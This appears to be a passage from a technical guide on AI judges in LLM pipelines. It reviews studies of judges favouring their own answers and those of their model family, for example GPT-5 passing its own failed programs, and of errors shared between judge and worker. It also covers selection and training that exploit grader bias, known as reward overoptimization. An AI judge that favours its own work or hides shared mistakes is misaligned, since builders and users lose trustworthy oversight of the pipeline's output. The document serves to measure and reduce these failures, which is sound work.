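If a = 0.6, h = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the score is 12 − 6 = 6 points. If m falls to 0.8, the score drops to zero, yet the judge still picks its own answer in 30% of the pairs where that answer should lose. A builder should therefore measure h directly.

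A poor judge can also get a high DBG score without favouring either model. On open-ended instructions, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased. However, the 0.5B model's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, which were nearly always better. A judge choosing at random would still have picked the 0.5B model's answers half the time, far more often than they deserved.

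### How much self-preference survives a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded how often the judge picked its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and recorded the judge's choices again. The excess is

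excess = Pr(judge picks its own worse answer) − Pr(judge picks another model's worse answer)

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones on a hard question will pick both at about the same rate, so its excess will be close to zero. The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Judge and test | Picks its own worse answer | Excess, in points |
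|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, competition mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B's choices were close to random. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A statistically significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset that Roytburg and colleagues list.

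The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, including reductions of more than 100% for several small models, so it may understate how much self-preference remains in a strong judge. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its original self-preference on mathematics, MMLU and programming, although each test had only 20 to 50 suitable questions.

The negative result for GPT-4 should also be interpreted carefully, because its comparison answers came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Those answers had lost to the same rivals as GPT-4's but may still have been better, so GPT-4 could have been right to pick them more often.

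The control separates favouritism from the judge's other errors, but those errors still harm a pipeline. On the MMLU questions in the table, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62% of the time, and it would still have picked the wrong answer about 43% of the time if another model had written an equally wrong one. Having a different model write the rewrites would address only the 19-point difference. Reducing the other errors would take a better judge or a test.

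### Self-preference with a fixed rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether asking about specific criteria reduces a judge's favouritism, using 12 judges and three benchmarks. In IFEval, software can check each criterion, such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, the judge predicted whether a program would pass a given test. HealthBench has criteria written by people for medical conversations, and the study used the majority verdict of five models as the reference.

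They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. Their ratio, HSPP-R (for "harmful self-preference propensity"), is

HSPP-R = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table also gives the two rates, because a ratio can be large when the second rate is tiny.

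| Judge and benchmark | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, IFEval | 35.9% | 36.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |

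GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it marked more than a third of its own failed solutions as correct. Only 337 of its tens of thousands of verdicts were on these failed solutions, so they hardly affected its overall accuracy. A builder who checks only overall accuracy could miss a problem this large.

A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which could explain some of the ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. On 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed, GPT-5 passed its own program about five and a half times as often as Claude's. Difficulty alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But GPT-5 may have misread a problem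 when writing the program and then misread it the same way when judging, which would be a repeated error rather than favouritism.

The IFEval result for GPT-5 is much weaker evidence because it rests on seven of 32 failures and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 2.5. Strong models fail so few easy criteria that even a large benchmark may contain few useful cases.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected after adjusting for its general strictness, which could change the ranking of closely matched systems. The bias was larger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. On IFEval, comparing two answers produced a much stronger bias than checking criteria, so a fixed rubric seems to help.

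### Comparing judges on the same answer

To hold the quality of an answer constant without an answer key, researchers can have several judges rate the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without authors' names. The main measure is

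rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Ranks are safer than scores here because a judge that is lenient with everyone still has to assign the same eight ranks.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. In simulated conversations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

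This is the best evidence that current models favour their own work, but it doesn't show that the bias is harmful. The measure compares each judge with other models, without a doctor's ranking to establish which was right. A model whose standard for a good answer includes listing every possible diagnosis will write answers that way and rank them highly. The seven other judges may be right to rank those answers lower, or they may share a mistake.

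Comparing judges on the same answers also shows whether they favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of older open models compared answers from those families, though no model judged its own answers. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available wins, while judges from the other families gave the same answers 42.1%. The Yi judge therefore favoured a weak relative by 7.6 points, even though 49.7% looks neutral by itself. Across the four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Adjusting for human preferences didn't reduce the effect, but the two annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so the adjustment may have missed some differences in quality.

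Newer models can show much larger family effects on particular tasks. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed incorrect answers from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, nearly 12 times as often as incorrect answers from unrelated models. Replacing the judge with another model from the same company may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

### Length, familiar wording and self-recognition

A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will seem to favour its own work. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's answers into four groups by length. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no steady trend. Length therefore matters on some tasks, perhaps because longer programs are harder to check, but it can't be the general cause of self-preference.

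A judge may instead favour familiar wording. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next token in a text. For the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study, tokens in answers from their own model family were about twice as probable as those in other answers. Adjusting for perplexity reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference, since a text may also be easy to predict because its content matches the answer the model would give.

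Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. They couldn't test the higher-perplexity groups reliably, because judges rarely assign high perplexity to their own writing.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style before the judges saw them. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Style therefore seems to account for part of the effect, at least in those older models.

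Panickssery and colleagues proposed self-recognition as the explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On IFEval the difference was small, 1.16 against 1.09. A judge may also be more likely to claim answers it thinks are good, which would produce the same pattern without recognition causing the preference.

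### Why hiding the author isn't enough

An author label can shift a score even when the label is false. Chae and colleagues, whose experiment with labels was described earlier, had ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the selections contained no model's own wording. All ten models then judged the selections.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Most of this difference arose because some models made good selections, which nearly every judge scored highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the difference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. It fell to almost zero when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of those judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring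 scores.

The judges then scored selections of similar quality, each labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. Selections labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "other", while the actual author made no measurable difference. Six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other". With research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

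Pipelines can add these labels by accident. A prompt may refer to "your revised version", or the conversation history may include the judge's rewrite as its own earlier message. These clues are easy to remove, and the judge can grade without them.

However, the doctors' questions produced a bias of 1.22 places with authorship hidden. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the model names on 200 questions, the bias fell by about 0.09 places. This doesn't contradict the label experiment, because a model name is different from the words "your own". A judge may not identify which name is its own, and the other models' names may also affect its rankings. Hiding authorship removes the effect of a label, but the style and content of an answer can still be enough to produce self-preference.

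### Testing a judge against its own rewrites

The published rates differ so much between models and tasks that a builder needs to test the pipeline's own judge. This test looks for cases where the judge prefers its own rewrite to a better draft:

1. **Collect pairs.** Find 200 tasks on which the worker's draft is right and the judge's rewrite is wrong, according to tests or people.
2. **Remove clues to the author.** Delete model names and phrases such as "improved version", and give both answers the same formatting.
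3. **Run the judge.** Show it every pair in both orders, and count a mistake only if it picks the rewrite both times. Record split verdicts separately.
4. **Run a second judge.** Use the same pairs and prompt with a model from a family that wrote neither answer.
5. **Compare the mistakes pair by pair.** Count the pairs that only the first judge got wrong and those that only the second got wrong.
6. **Repeat with another author.** Replace the judge's rewrites with wrong rewrites from a third model, preferably from another family again.

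Collecting the pairs may be the hardest part. In the made-up critic example, revision spoiled 48 right answers in 1,000 tasks, so finding 200 such cases would take about 4,200 tasks. Asking the strong model to rewrite every draft, including those the critic approved, would produce more pairs.

Suppose the judge wrongly keeps its own rewrite in 60 of the 200 invented pairs, or 30%. That alone doesn't establish favouritism, because some wrong rewrites may look convincing to any judge. The second judge makes the same mistake in 36 pairs, or 18%, so the first judge's error rate is 12 percentage points higher.

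The second judge must not be related to the worker, because a related judge might favour the draft and make too few mistakes. A family preference of 8 points, about the largest that Awuni and colleagues found, would account for two thirds of the 12-point excess.

### How many pairs the claim needs

Suppose both judges are wrong on 24 of the invented pairs, only the first is wrong on 36, and only the second is wrong on 12. The excess is 36 − 12 = 24 pairs. Its standard error is about the square root of 36 + 12, or 6.9 pairs, which is 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 5 to 19 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

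To plan a test, let q be the share of pairs on which exactly one judge is wrong, and e the smallest excess worth detecting. The number of pairs that gives a 90% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 10.5 × q / e²

With q = 0.24, detecting a 12-point excess takes about 175 pairs, a 6-point excess 700 and a 3-point excess 2,800. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 119 paired observations, but for a slightly larger effect of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with about 0.25 for the invented 12-point excess.

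The 12 points show that the first judge makes more mistakes on these pairs. They don't yet show that it does so because it wrote the rewrites, since the second judge may simply be more accurate. The pairs with a third model's rewrites can test this:

| Who wrote the wrong rewrite | First judge's mistakes | Second judge's mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first judge | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 12 points |
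| A third model | 44 of 200 (22%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 5 points |

The first judge does 5 points worse even when neither answer is its own, which leaves 7 points that may be due to favouritism. If the judges disagree about as often on the new pairs, the standard error of those 7 points is about 4.9, so the result could be chance. Establishing a 7-point effect would take about 1,000 pairs of each type. A builder who can't run that many can still conclude that the second judge judges these pairs better, but not why.

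### What to change if the excess is real

Before letting the second judge choose between drafts and rewrites, the builder should also collect pairs in which the rewrite is better, because a judge that always picked the draft would make no mistakes in this test.

Suppose that on those pairs the first judge wrongly picks the draft 5% of the time and the second does so 20% of the time, and that, as in the critic example, rewriting repairs 70 wrong answers and spoils 48 right ones. Each of these 118 tasks has one right answer to choose. The first judge would pick it in about 100 cases and the second in about 95. Replacing the first judge with the second would remove the self-preference but lower the pipeline's accuracy.

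It's often better if the judge doesn't write the work it will judge. The judge can send comments and let the worker revise, or a model from another family can do the rewriting. If the judge has to rewrite, the software can keep the worker's draft unless the rewrite passes a test that the draft fails, so the choice doesn't depend on which version the judge prefers.

Where no test exists, specific criteria are safer than asking which answer is better. A third model can rewrite both candidates in one style before the judge sees them, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The rewrite might correct an error or introduce one, so the pipeline should still deliver the original text. Another option is a panel of judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five models reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, which is still far from 1.

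Having the same judge reason more does not reliably reduce its self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning had inconsistent effects. On competition mathematics, the excess for Qwen2.5-14B was −2.8 points without reasoning and 18.4 with it. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The higher setting may still be worth using for its accuracy if the builder then repeats the self-preference test.

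## Measuring the errors that judge and workers share

A judge that doesn't favour its own work can still accept a bad answer because it makes the same mistake as the worker. For example, a worker writing invoicing software in Python might assume that round(2.5) gives 3. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the result is 2. A judge that makes the same assumption and reads the code without running it will miss the error.

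### What shared errors let through

In the invented set of 1,000 tasks, the workers get 200 wrong. Suppose the judge also answers every task, without seeing the workers' answers, and gets 100 wrong. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the judge would be wrong on about 10% of the workers' 200 errors, so both would be wrong on 20 tasks. Suppose the count is actually 80:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
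|---|---|---|---|
| Workers right | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Workers wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely the two sets of errors overlap. If w is the workers' error rate, j the judge's and b the share of tasks on which both are wrong, then

φ = (b − wj) / √(w(1 − w) × j(1 − j)) = (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.5

A phi of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. The highest possible value here is 0.67 rather than 1, because the judge makes half as many errors as the workers.

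If the judge accepts an answer only when it would have given the same one, and the two models always make the same mistake when both are wrong, then with phi at 0.5 the judge accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones. With unrelated errors, it would accept 20 wrong answers and reject 80 right ones. A test of the judge's accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference, because its verdicts are 90% accurate in both cases.

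A phi of 0.5 is high but realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), phi averaged 0.39 across pairs of judges and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. Both figures are for correlations between judges, so a builder still has to measure how much the judge's errors overlap with those of the pipeline's own workers.

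### Where the simplification fails

Two models can give different wrong answers to the same task. Suppose the right answer is 14. If the worker gives 12 and the judge would have given 15, the judge will probably reject the 12. If the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 60% of the 80 tasks, the judge would accept 48 wrong answers rather than 80.

A judge can also accept a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given itself. The worker's reasoning can mislead it, as happened to the reviewer that copied an incomplete list of primes. Some judges may lean towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong solutions accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges. Shared mistakes or a general tendency to accept answers could each produce that pattern.

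Judges can also reject answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) set judges' thresholds so high that the judges accepted only 35% of answers to trivia questions. Between two thirds and four fifths of the Qwen judge's rejections were on questions that it answered correctly when asked directly. The overlap between two models' own answers indicates which errors the judge is likely to miss, but a builder also has to check the judge's verdicts.

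### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The table shows the averages and some results of a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The last row combines three of the regression's coefficients.

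| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of a shared base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

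Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. On Helm, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The rise with accuracy is a concern for pipelines with a strong judge, because upgrading both the judge and the workers may make their remaining errors more alike. But they should also make fewer errors, so the number they share could still fall. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leaderboards can't show whether the trend continues among the newest ones.

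The researchers found a similar result on a task that wasn't multiple choice. Twenty models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, and more strongly for more accurate models. Because these ratings are subjective, some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the researchers.

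In another experiment, each judge marked another model's answer as right whenever it matched the judge's own, as in the invented example. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underestimated stronger ones. When a strong judge grades weaker workers, this rule therefore makes their work look better than it is. In the invented set, the judge would accept 860 answers, or 86%, when only 80% are right.

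### CAPA, a measure that counts matching mistakes

Phi records only whether each model was right, so it can't distinguish a shared mistake from two different ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that can. They named it CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement", and it has three steps:

1. Find the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions, c_obs, is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities.
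2. Find the agreement expected by chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and k the number of options. Two independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options would agree at the rate c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1).
3. Correct for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

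Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, where the right answer is option A on the first and option B on the second. The first model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The observed agreement is the average of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.505. CAPA is then (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21. The models would be identical under a measure that used only their top choices, because both choose A on both questions.

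A builder who has only final answers can give the chosen option a probability of 1. For free-text answers, where two independent models would almost never make the same mistake by chance, c_exp becomes the product of the two accuracies. In the invented set that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The table shows how the result depends on the 80 tasks that both models get wrong:

| Tasks with the same wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted | Phi | CAPA |
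|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

CAPA stays above zero even when no wrong answers match because it also counts agreement on right answers. The two models are both right on 780 tasks, compared with 720 expected by chance. For a pipeline, the number of matching wrong answers is therefore worth reporting alongside CAPA.

### Similar models get higher scores

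To test whether similarity affects verdicts, Goel and colleagues asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each judge, as measured by CAPA. Nine judges then graded the free-text answers without an answer key. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

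Part of this correlation reflects ability, because a capable judge resembles other capable models and those models deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and at or below 0.45 for each of the four largest judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

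The control is imperfect because a model's accuracy can change when the options are removed. The study also can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores. The researchers note that this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Still, the correlation held for all nine judges, so a judge's approval is weaker evidence when the judge resembles the worker.

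### Five samples and a stricter baseline

One answer per question can misrepresent a model that changes its answer between runs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore asked 38 models each question five times, on ten benchmarks. For two models this gives 25 pairs of answers per question. Their measure is

CWA = pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer / pairs in which at least one model is wrong

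Suppose a worker gives one wrong answer three times and the right answer twice, while the judge gives the same wrong answer twice and the right one three times. Both give the wrong answer in 3 × 2 = 6 of the 25 pairs, and both are right in another 6. CWA leaves out the pairs where both are right, so for this question it is 6 / 19, or 32%. With only one answer from each model, the most likely result is that the worker is wrong and the judge is right.

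Tieman and Markou also changed the baseline. CAPA treats every wrong option as equally attractive, but some wrong options attract almost every model. They estimated this attraction from the other 36 models by calculating h, the average chance that two of those models' wrong answers to the same question match. If the pair's error rates are p₁ and p₂, the expected rate is

CWA_exp = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

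The excess is (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp). In the invented set with 48 matching mistakes, CWA is 48 / 220, or 0.22. If h is 0.6, CWA_exp is 0.04 and the excess is 0.18.

The real models also shared more mistakes than this baseline predicted. The excess was larger for pairs of models that wrote more alike when answering unrelated, open-ended questions. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. The researchers measured similarity by compressing pairs of replies together, since replies with common patterns compress into a smaller file. They removed the part of this measure explained by which characters the replies used.

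This test could help a builder shortlist judges before collecting any known answers. But the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The researchers also didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a pipeline.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Two models may make errors on the same tasks only because those tasks are hard. In the invented set, suppose that 100 tasks are very hard, and that the workers get 90 of them wrong and the judge 87. On the other 900 tasks, the workers make 110 errors and the judge 13. If the errors are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong on about 78 hard tasks and 2 others. The total is still 80 and phi is still 0.5, even though task difficulty is the only reason their errors are correlated.

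Published correlations could reflect differences in question difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between models in which questions they answered correctly, and takes this as support for using other models' accuracy to measure a question's difficulty. Tieman and Markou's baseline doesn't remove the effect of difficulty either. It accounts for some wrong answers being more attractive than others, but its p₁p₂ term assumes that a given model has the same chance of failing on every question.

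Goel and colleagues tested the objection by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Average similarity was nearly constant across the groups and rose only slightly for the hardest questions, so difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason more capable models looked more alike.

A tempting option might lead two models to choose the same wrong answer, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' choices with people's on 502 reading questions. The models' choices identified people's most common wrong answer on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% for random guessing.

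Models also share errors on questions that have no answer options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. The models tended to miss in the same direction, which difficulty alone wouldn't explain. Mistakes in the answer key could explain this, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

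The cause of shared errors affects the choice of remedy more than the number of bad answers that get through. A tempting mistake that misleads both models passes the judge as easily as one they learned from the same training data. But if difficulty causes most of the overlap, another judge of similar ability will probably miss the same errors, and the builder needs a stronger judge or a test. If the overlap is particular to one worker and one judge, a different judge may catch many of the errors. Comparing candidate judges on the same worker errors helps to distinguish these cases, because every candidate faces equally hard tasks and equally tempting mistakes.

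### Comparing candidate judges

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For a pipeline, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect tasks with known answers on which the workers have made about 200 errors. If a judge would miss 40% of them, the standard error is about 3.5 points. With only 50 errors it would be about 7.
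2. Have each candidate judge answer every task unaided. It should have the tools it will use as a judge but not the plan, the workers' answers or their reasoning.
3. Repeat this about five times to separate the judge's stable mistakes from noise.
4. Fill in the four counts for each worker separately, because a judge may share many errors with one worker and few with another.
5. Count the tasks on which the judge and the worker gave the same wrong answer. For long answers, a person may have to decide whether the mistakes match.
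6. Read the shared errors and correct the answer key where it is wrong.
7. Show the judge the workers' right and wrong answers in the normal judging prompt, and compare its verdicts with what the counts predict.

If the tasks are multiple choice, the order of the options should change between repeats. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that models' preference for certain answer letters could create patterns in their errors, though most of the effect came from one very small model. Using the same random seed or the same set of worked examples for every question created further patterns, so these should vary too.

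Reading the shared errors can also reveal a problem with the rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of judge often disagreed with human raters in the same places. Possible causes included conventions that the raters followed but the rubric never stated. If unstated conventions are the cause, the builder should rewrite the rubric before replacing the judge.

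Suppose the test compares two invented judges, and that each accepts exactly the answers that match its own:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when answering unaided | 100 | 130 |
| Wrong worker answers accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Right worker answers rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Phi with the workers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 90.7% | 94.7% |

Judge A is more accurate than Judge B, but it accepts twice as many wrong answers. A accepts 40 more wrong answers than B, while B rejects 70 more right ones, so B is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

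Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a related figure that they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − the worker's accuracy

The measure estimates how much accuracy would improve if a worker kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The estimate is 10.7 points for judge A and 14.7 for judge B. In tests on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, the measure predicted the real improvement well, but it doesn't account for the computation those attempts require. Judge B rejects 250 of the 1,000 first answers and judge A rejects 140, so the workers would have to try again more often under B.

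Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the judge and the worker came from different families, and the smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that solved the problems better also accepted more wrong answers from their own family. A judge from another family is therefore a sensible first candidate, but family is an unreliable guide. Among the 15 models that made numerical estimates, pairs from the same family were not clearly more correlated than other pairs.

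Having the judge complete every task unaided may cost too much on a long job, such as building an application. The builder can instead ask the judge and the workers the same short factual questions on which the work depends, such as what round(2.5) returns. To find shared errors that these questions miss, the builder can give each candidate judge real failures from the workers and compare which ones each judge accepts.

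## How one grader changes what the pipeline produces

Any judge will make some errors, and selecting drafts by its verdicts tends to favour the ones it overrates. The winning drafts are therefore more overrated, on average, than the full set of drafts. Revision and training repeat this selection, which can make the effect larger.

### Picking the best of several drafts

Suppose a judge scores each draft as

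score = quality + bias

where bias is the amount by which the judge overrates or underrates that particular draft, and stays the same on every call. (A judge that is equally generous to every draft causes no trouble here, because the extra points cancel out in a comparison.)

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus the grader's bias, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of four drafts then scores 1.46 above the mean, but its quality is only 0.73 above the mean. With 16 drafts, the gains are 2.50 in score and 1.25 in quality, so in both cases half of the gain in score is bias. Choosing with a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.03 with four drafts and by 1.77 with 16.

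More generally, if V_q and V_b are the variances of quality and bias,

gain in quality = gain in score × V_q / (V_q + V_b)

| Spread of the bias | Best of 4: score, quality | Best of 16: score, quality | Share of the gain that is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of quality | 1.15, 0.92 | 1.97, 1.58 | 20% |
| Equal to that of quality | 1.46, 0.73 | 2.50, 1.25 | 50% |
| Twice that of quality | 2.30, 0.46 | 3.95, 0.79 | 80% |

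The most biased judge's scores show the largest gain, although the drafts it selects improve the least. The bias's share of influence on selection depends on how much the bias varies between drafts compared with how much their quality varies. If better workers produce drafts of nearly equal quality, a bias that once decided only close calls will decide most choices, even if it hasn't grown.

Asking the same judge again doesn't correct its bias. If random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, affects the score, the highest-scoring of four candidates gains 0.59 each in quality and bias. Averaging many calls removes the noise, but this raises both gains to 0.73.

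### When more selection lowers quality

In this simple model, extra drafts always help a little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but it couldn't explain their results, because quality rose and then fell.

They studied reward models, which give an answer a score that should predict how much people would like it. Human ratings are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and supplied the "true" scores. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then picked or trained outputs by the smaller models' scores. When they picked the best of n drafts, the true score followed

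R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the chosen outputs differ from what the worker normally writes. For the best of n drafts, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, and it still held at 60,000.

The true score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at about 148 drafts, and picking from 60,000 would be hardly better than picking from four. Few pipelines generate 148 drafts, so choosing among a handful probably stays on the rising part of the curve, though training can go much further along it.

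Reward models that were larger or had more data gave better true scores. A larger worker gained less from the selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferred answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall.

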